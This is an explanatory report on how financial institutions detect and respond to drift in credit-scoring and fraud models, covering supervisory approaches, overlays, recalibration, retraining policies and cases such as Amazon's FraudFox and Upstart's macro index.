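Supporters of principles over prescriptive rules argue that no single test suits every model. Simulating the 2008 crisis may be informative for a mortgage score but useless for a card fraud model. Technology also changes faster than rules do, and even the Treasury Committee conceded that this makes prescriptive regulation difficult. Banks seem content with the present approach. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that several participants in the Bank of England's discussions with firms called SS1/23 a pragmatic help in adopting AI, though some also doubted that current methods of managing model risk can last as AI spreads.

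Models can also become tailored to a fixed test. The Home Credit entrants found a way to raise their scores with worse predictions, and the network that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained against one attack seems to have partly learned to recognise that attack's alterations. If a supervisor published a fixed set of attacks, banks could prepare their models for those attacks and remain vulnerable to others.

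The argument for prescribed tests is that a bank that chooses its own test can choose an easy one, and nobody can compare its result with another bank's. The mismatched ratings that the PRA found suggest that firms don't always apply even their own rules. The Treasury Committee also complained that firms get little practical clarity on how existing rules apply to AI. The argument is stronger for attacks than for drift, because neither SR 26-2 nor SS1/23 specifically calls for an adversarial test, so a bank could follow either closely without ever running one.

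Nobody seems to have measured how many model failures either approach prevents. But a supervisor could get much of the benefit of a prescribed test without fixing its content. It could require every bank to report the same few results, such as the default rate in each score band in a crisis replay and the money lost to a red team that can change only what an applicant controls. If the supervisor supplied new scenarios and attacks each year, and showed them to banks only after they had submitted their models, developers would find it much harder to tune a model just to pass the test.

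## What institutions do when a model drifts

A firm usually needs months to replace a model that has drifted, so it starts with changes that are quick to make and easy to undo. The table lists the usual responses from fastest to slowest, with approximate times. Internal approval often takes longer than the technical work.

| Response | Typical time | What it repairs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
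| New rule or block | Minutes to days | Losses from one known pattern | Service to honest customers who fit the pattern |
| Moved cut-off | Hours to days | Too many bad approvals, or too many alerts | Sound business near the cut-off |
| More manual review | Days to weeks | Decisions the model no longer makes reliably | Waiting times, and analysts' other work |
| Overlay | Weeks to a few months | A risk the model leaves out | Consistency, if guesswork replaces analysis |
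| Recalibration | Weeks, once outcomes are known | Probabilities | Next year's probabilities, if last year was unusual |
| Retraining | Days for some fraud models, months for credit | Ranking and probabilities | Good patterns, if the new labels are bad |
| Redesign | Many months | Missing inputs or an unsuitable method | Reliability in conditions nobody has tested |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off, months to replace | Further errors by the model | Capacity, if the work falls to people |

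### Rules, cut-offs and reviewers

Suppose thieves test stolen cards at one online shop, and in a day the shop receives 300 fraudulent and 2,700 honest payments under €20. If the payment firm blocks all small payments there, it refuses nine honest payments for every fraudulent one. If it blocks only cards new to the shop, it might stop 280 of the fraudulent payments and refuse 400 honest ones.

When a firm adds a rule to block fraud at one shop, the thieves will soon move to another, and from then on the rule stops only honest customers. The firm may not notice, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. To find outdated rules, the firm can give each rule an expiry date and see what happens when it lapses, or test old rules against recent evidence, as SR-Fraud did at Coinbase.

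Moving the cut-off affects every case near it, not just one pattern. It changes how many cases the firm approves but not their order, so it works well only if the model still ranks them correctly. The best cut-off also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that gives every order its own cut-off. The system passes an order without investigation if its probability of fraud is below

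(c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f).

Here v is the value of the order, c the cost of an investigation, f the cost of annoying an honest customer with an investigation, m the profit margin, and d the share of the order's value that Amazon loses if it approves a fraudulent one. With c = $5, f = $20, m = 10% and d = 90%, the cut-off is 43% for a $50 order, 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order.

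The formula treats every honest order that Amazon investigates as a lost sale. If Amazon still earns its margin on the honest orders that investigators clear, the cut-off becomes (c + f) / (vd + f). That is 5% for the $500 order and 0.6% for the $5,000 order, so Amazon would investigate many more of its expensive orders.

A firm can also widen the range of scores that it sends to analysts. This protects the firm from the model's errors and produces new labels, but the firm soon runs out of analysts. Deng tested the rule described earlier, which automates an action only if random audits support it, on three public datasets with simulated audits. Analysts would have had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of cases, even with no allowance for changes in risk since the audits. At the lowest of these rates, a firm that screens a million payments a month would need 240,000 reviews, whereas the investigators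 in the earlier example had time for 5,795.

More auditing can reduce analysts' workload, but only up to a point. The firm needs evidence from audits before it can automate cases that would otherwise stay with analysts. If it audits too much, the audits take up the time that automation was meant to save.

### Overlays

When a bank knows of a risk that its model leaves out, it can add an adjustment, called an overlay, to the model's output. The best evidence on overlays comes from provisions, the money banks set aside for expected loan losses. The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks to consider forward-looking information even when they have no historical data on a risk. In the pandemic, banks used overlays because the data used to build their models included no lockdowns.

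The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed 51 banks and found that overlays still made up about a quarter of provisions on performing loans at the end of 2023, with no visible downward trend. In the third quarter of 2022, according to an ECB blog post, provisions were 0.43% of these loans, of which overlays contributed 0.12 percentage points. Overlays' share of provisions varied widely between banks, from zero to well above 70%.

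The ECB prefers an overlay to modelling a new risk without enough data. It also criticises banks that account for every new risk through its effect on GDP. A trade war might leave GDP unchanged and still bankrupt some exporters, so an overlay for exporters would capture losses that the GDP forecast misses.

Many banks apply their overlays to total losses without reconsidering which loans have become riskier. Under IFRS 9, a bank provides for one year of expected losses on an ordinary loan, but for lifetime expected losses once the loan's risk has risen significantly. Suppose a loan has an expected loss of €50 over one year and €200 over its life. A 20% overlay adds €10 to the €50 provision, while reclassifying the loan adds €150. Only 49% of the banks let their overlays affect this classification at least partly, up from 43% a year earlier.

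Overlays also give managers some control over reported profits. At the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, but the provisions calculated by their models weren't linked to profits in this way. The ECB takes this as a sign that banks use overlays to smooth earnings. The correlation isn't proof, because lending that earns more may also carry more of the new risks that models miss. But a third of the banks relied too heavily on subjective judgement, which would make smoothing hard to detect.

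It is hard to tell how many overlays remain in place after the reason for them has gone. The ECB finds it plausible that they have persisted, because new risks replaced the pandemic and its supervisors demanded that banks cover those risks. The audit firm Forvis Mazars found that the weight of overlays was still falling at the end of 2024. The consultancy Zanders reports that banks widely reduced overlays in 2024 but not in 2025.

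A constant total could mean that banks closed their pandemic overlays and opened justified new ones, or that they kept the old ones under a new name. "Umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks at once, make it impossible to tell which happened, because there is no single event after which they are no longer justified.

An overlay on provisions protects the bank's accounts but doesn't change who gets a loan. If a lender also applies one to its approval model, it has to remove the overlay when it updates the model. Suppose an overlay raises the predicted odds of default by half, which turns a 4% probability of default into 5.9%. If the lender later recalibrates the model to predict 5.9% by itself but leaves the overlay in place, the probability becomes 8.6%, and the lender may refuse a borrower it should have approved.

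### What recalibration can't restore

The simplest way to recalibrate a model's probabilities is to add the single constant described earlier. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can correct different parts of the score range by different amounts, but it never gives a case a lower PD than one whose original PD was lower.

Recalibration can't repair the ranking if it can't reverse the order of the model's scores. Suppose a model gives two equally large groups probabilities of default (PDs) of 3% and 6%, but after a shock 8% of the first group and 4% of the second default. Adding a constant to the PDs leaves the groups in the wrong order. Isotonic regression gives both groups a PD of 6%, the closest fit that doesn't reverse them. The lender now expects the right number of defaults but can no longer tell which group is riskier. It has to change the model to rank them correctly.

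### A lender that recalibrates to the economy

The American company Upstart runs a lending marketplace whose AI models set approvals and interest rates for personal loans. The models include a correction for the state of the economy, which Upstart updates regularly. According to CUInsight's *Leaders in Lending*, the need for this correction became clear when loan repayments were at a historic high in 2021 and the situation had reversed by mid-2022. A model calibrated to 2021 would have predicted too few defaults in mid-2022.

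Upstart launched the Upstart Macro Index (UMI) in March 2023 to separate the economy's effect on defaults from that of the borrowers (Upstart, 2023). An index of 1.25 means the economy has raised defaults 25% above a fixed baseline. The company then adjusts its models "to conservatively account for the most recent trend". Loans can still perform as expected for investors when the index is high, if their interest rates already allow for it. In an example from Upstart's *Leaders in Lending*, loans priced for an index of 2.0 have 10% fewer defaults than expected if the index turns out to be 1.8.

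In the summer of 2025 the index rose modestly, and Upstart's models approved fewer applicants and set higher interest rates. Upstart (2025) reported on its November earnings call that the share of applications that became loans had fallen from 23.9% to 20.6%, even though the number of applications was the highest in more than three years. The company made 428,056 loans that quarter, about 69,000 fewer than the same applications would have produced at the earlier conversion rate. Pape reports in *Upstart stock drops as AI model ‘overreacts’ to macro signals* that lending totaled $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that the shares fell by 14.8%.

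The company gave several accounts of what happened. Its press release described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Its chief executive called the tightening a "speed bump" and, according to Pape, admitted that the model was overreacting. The chief technology officer attributed the tightening partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and chance variation in the data (American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*). These accounts are compatible, since a model designed to react quickly will sometimes react to noise.

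The index is an estimate and can be revised. In a 2026 release, Upstart lowered its figure for March from 1.42 to 1.37. A lender with a baseline PD of 8% would have used 11.4% before the revision and 11.0% after it, a difference large enough to change decisions near the cut-off. Correcting more slowly would have saved some good loans in 2025, but it would also delay the response to a lasting rise. On 3 November 2026, Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53, above its range of 1.35 to 1.45 from October 2025 to January 2026.

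### How often to retrain

Retraining can repair the ranking because it lets the model learn new links between inputs and default, but every new version needs data, testing and approval. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) treat the timing of updates as a control problem. They compare four policies on 1.35 million loans, using gradient-boosted trees with ten inputs. They trained the first model on loans made before 2010 and tested on each year from 2010 to 2018. They set the cost of retraining at five units and of recalibration at one.

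One policy updates the model only when a drift signal is high. The signal averages how far the numerical and categorical inputs have moved from recent years. If the drift is small, the lender does nothing. If it is moderate, the lender recalibrates the model only if its predicted probabilities have become poor. If it is severe, the lender retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if ranking or calibration has crossed an alarm level.

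| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update when the drift signal is high | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

Yearly recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the actual default rates without changing the ranking. The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. Its cost adds up to 12 only if the first training is included. On that basis, never updating would cost 5 and yearly recalibration would cost 14.

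Rahman and Tabassum recommend this policy because it had the lowest volatility, meaning the average yearly change in AUROC and calibration error. But volatility rises when a model improves as well as when it gets worse, and it is zero for a model that is equally bad every year. A nearly identical policy with one fewer recalibration had the same AUROC, a lower cost of 11 and a smaller calibration error of 2.6 points, so most lenders would probably prefer it.

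The evidence for lower volatility is also weak. Rahman and Tabassum set the thresholds using the same nine years they tested the policy on, and the uncertainty ranges of all four policies overlap. For the model that was never updated, the measured volatility falls outside its uncertainty range, probably because resampling the years breaks up their order.

All the updates probably look better than they would in practice. The model for 2015, for example, was trained on loans made between 2012 and 2014. These loans have the same dates and form as LendingClub's, which run for three or five years, so many of the 2014 loans would not have had a final outcome by 2015. The policy also does nothing when the inputs are stable, even if the lender can see from recorded outcomes that concept drift has made the probabilities badly wrong.

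### When new data make a model worse

Retraining a model on recent data makes sense only if those data are a better guide to the future than older data. A payment holiday can make them a worse one. Suppose 4% of borrowers defaulted before a recession and 6% would default during it, but a payment holiday keeps half of that 6% out of default. A model retrained on the new data would predict a default rate of 3%. The old model would predict 4%, which is closer to the 6% who default when the holiday ends.

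A new model can learn from wrong fraud labels if customers haven't yet reported the fraud or a thief has poisoned the data. Adversarial training can help, but it sometimes makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases.

The amount of data matters too. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which discarding old data faster lets a model adapt sooner but makes it more likely to learn a chance pattern. Rather than discard data by age, the paper's method uses the kind of classifier described earlier to find the past loans that look most like current ones, then gives them more weight or uses them to check the new model. In a recession, loans from the previous recession could then count for more than loans from last year.

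Qian and colleagues report that their method gives better results on LendingClub data than the usual ways of splitting the data. But it compares only inputs, so it would also favour past loans that resemble current ones even if such loans now carry a different risk.

A firm can limit the damage by running the new model alongside the old one before switching. If their predictions differ most for borrowers on payment holidays, the firm knows to check those borrowers' labels. It should also keep the old model so that it can switch back.

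### Reweighting fraud indicators at Amazon

FraudFox avoids full retraining by changing only how much weight it gives to existing fraud indicators, each of which may itself be a model. It combines them in a logistic regression. When the outcome of an order arrives, a Kalman filter, a method for updating estimates as new observations come in, adjusts the weights:

new weight = old weight + a · K · (outcome − prediction).

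K is larger when the filter's weights are less certain, and the factor a sets the extra influence of a new observation. Suppose K is 0.1 for one indicator and the system gave an order a 20% probability of fraud. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the indicator's weight rises by 0.08 with a = 1 and by 0.24 with a = 3. If a is above 2, the update also makes the weights less certain, so the next observation counts for more and older data count for less.

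Orders near the boundary between passing and investigation get more influence, because Butler and colleagues expect criminals to look for amounts and scores just below it. Influence falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, so with a decay rate of 10, an order 0.05 away counts about 90 times as much as one 0.5 away. If the labels are right, this helps the system close a gap that criminals have found. But if some of those frauds go unreported, they are labeled honest and still have high influence, so the system could learn to let more of them through. Butler and colleagues don't test this.

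The system can also adjust to changes in review capacity. It calculates many sets of weights in advance and keeps a set only if no other set produces both more investigations and more fraud caught per investigation. If several investigators leave, a manager can switch to a set that requires fewer reviews without waiting for a new model.

Amazon uses FraudFox in production, and a chart shows lower losses after its introduction, but Butler and colleagues don't give the amount. They tested a sudden change using artificial data with one nearly perfect indicator and one nearly useless one, which swapped roles halfway through. Without adaptation, the error stayed high. Both versions of FraudFox recovered, and the one that forgets old data recovered faster. Such a swap is unlikely in practice, because criminals who defeat one indicator have no reason to make a useless one perfect at the same time.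 If a new kind of fraud triggers none of the indicators, changing their weights won't catch it.

### Adding the economy to the model

Recalibration and retraining both have to wait for outcomes from the new conditions. A lender can avoid this wait if its model already uses economic data and has learned how economic conditions affect default. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Yew Lee Tan, 2026) tests two ways of adding the unemployment rate and the change in house prices to a mortgage model.

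The obvious way is to add them as ordinary inputs. The other is to let them control how the model summarises a borrower's payment history. In a simple version, the summary each month is

new summary = α · old summary + this month's arrears.

A missed payment from six months ago has less than 2% of its original weight if α = 0.5, and 53% if α = 0.9. In Tan's model, unemployment and house prices can change α, how late a payment must be to count, and how much it counts. More arrears can never lower a borrower's risk score, whatever the economic conditions.

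Tan trained the model to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind in the two years after the loan's first anniversary. The training data covered US mortgages made up to 2005, and the test data covered mortgages made in 2007–09. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, supplied the records. A similar test used loans from 2015–16 for training and loans from 2020–21 for testing.

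| Test loans | Gain in AUROC when the economy controls the summary |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 2007–09 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| Freddie Mac, 2007–09 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Fannie Mae, 2020–21 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Freddie Mac, 2020–21 | 0.001 to 0.002, possibly zero |

Adding the same two series, unemployment and house prices, as ordinary inputs lowered AUROC by 0.002 on the 2007–09 Fannie Mae loans. The decision trees had learned their splits while unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6% and house prices were rising, but they were then used to score loans when unemployment was 10% and prices had fallen 13% in a year. In a test that mixed loans from all years, ordinary inputs did slightly better than Tan's method, so a developer who relied on a random test sample would have chosen the version that did worse in the crisis.

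The gain in 2007–09 is also less useful for lending decisions than it looks. Tan found that it came from comparing loans made in different periods, with no reliable improvement in ranking borrowers from the same period, which is what a lender choosing among this month's customers needs. The model learned that some years were riskier than others, which is closer to recalibrating before the outcomes arrive. The model also needs a year of payments on the loan, so it can help a lender manage existing mortgages but not decide on new applications.

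The result also depends on averaging five final models. With only one, the effect on the crisis loans ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018, depending on the random numbers used in training.

During the pandemic, unemployment reached 14.8%, but the default rate barely changed. It was 0.7% for loans made in 2020 and 1.0% for loans made in 2021, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% in the training years. Payment relief had broken the usual link between losing a job and falling behind, and it also changed how lenders recorded arrears. A model that had learned this link from an earlier recession could have predicted far too many defaults. Tan's study would not have revealed this error, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk.

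### Withdrawing a model

If no repair works, the firm has to stop using the model. A payment firm can switch off automatic blocking in minutes and send high-scoring payments to analysts. A lender that withdraws its main credit score may have to go back to an older one, trained on older data, or have underwriters decide applications by hand. If it receives 20,000 applications a week and its underwriters can assess 10,000, the queue grows by 10,000 every week. A fallback is therefore useful only if the lender has recently tested it and has the staff to run it.

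### Who pays for a mistaken response

A lender can be right to tighten credit in a downturn even if it refuses people who would have repaid. Suppose it earns €400 from a loan that is repaid and loses €6,000 on a default. At a PD of 4%, it expects to gain €144, and at 8% it expects to lose €112. If it doesn't know which PD is correct, it should refuse the loan only when the higher one is more than 56% likely. A weak signal, such as a small rise in an index that is often revised, would rarely justify refusing all such loans.

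This calculation leaves out the effect on the borrower. Someone who is refused refinancing may default as a result, and if many lenders react to the same signal in the same month, that person is less likely to find another lender. The extra defaults would then seem to confirm that the lenders were right to tighten. A single lender can't see this in its own data, since it has no outcomes for the people it refused.

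Broad measures also treat very different people alike. An overlay for all hospitality workers makes credit harder to get for a hotel's accountant as well as its seasonal waiters. A fraud rule against new delivery addresses stops both thieves and people who have just moved house. FraudFox does assign a cost to annoying an honest customer, but the firm sets that cost and may never record the loss of a customer who goes to a competitor after one refusal.

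A firm can reduce these costs by deciding in advance when to end each temporary measure. A lender might remove an overlay for energy prices once households have paid lower bills for six months. It might also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If those borrowers default no more often than before, the lender has evidence for loosening credit again.
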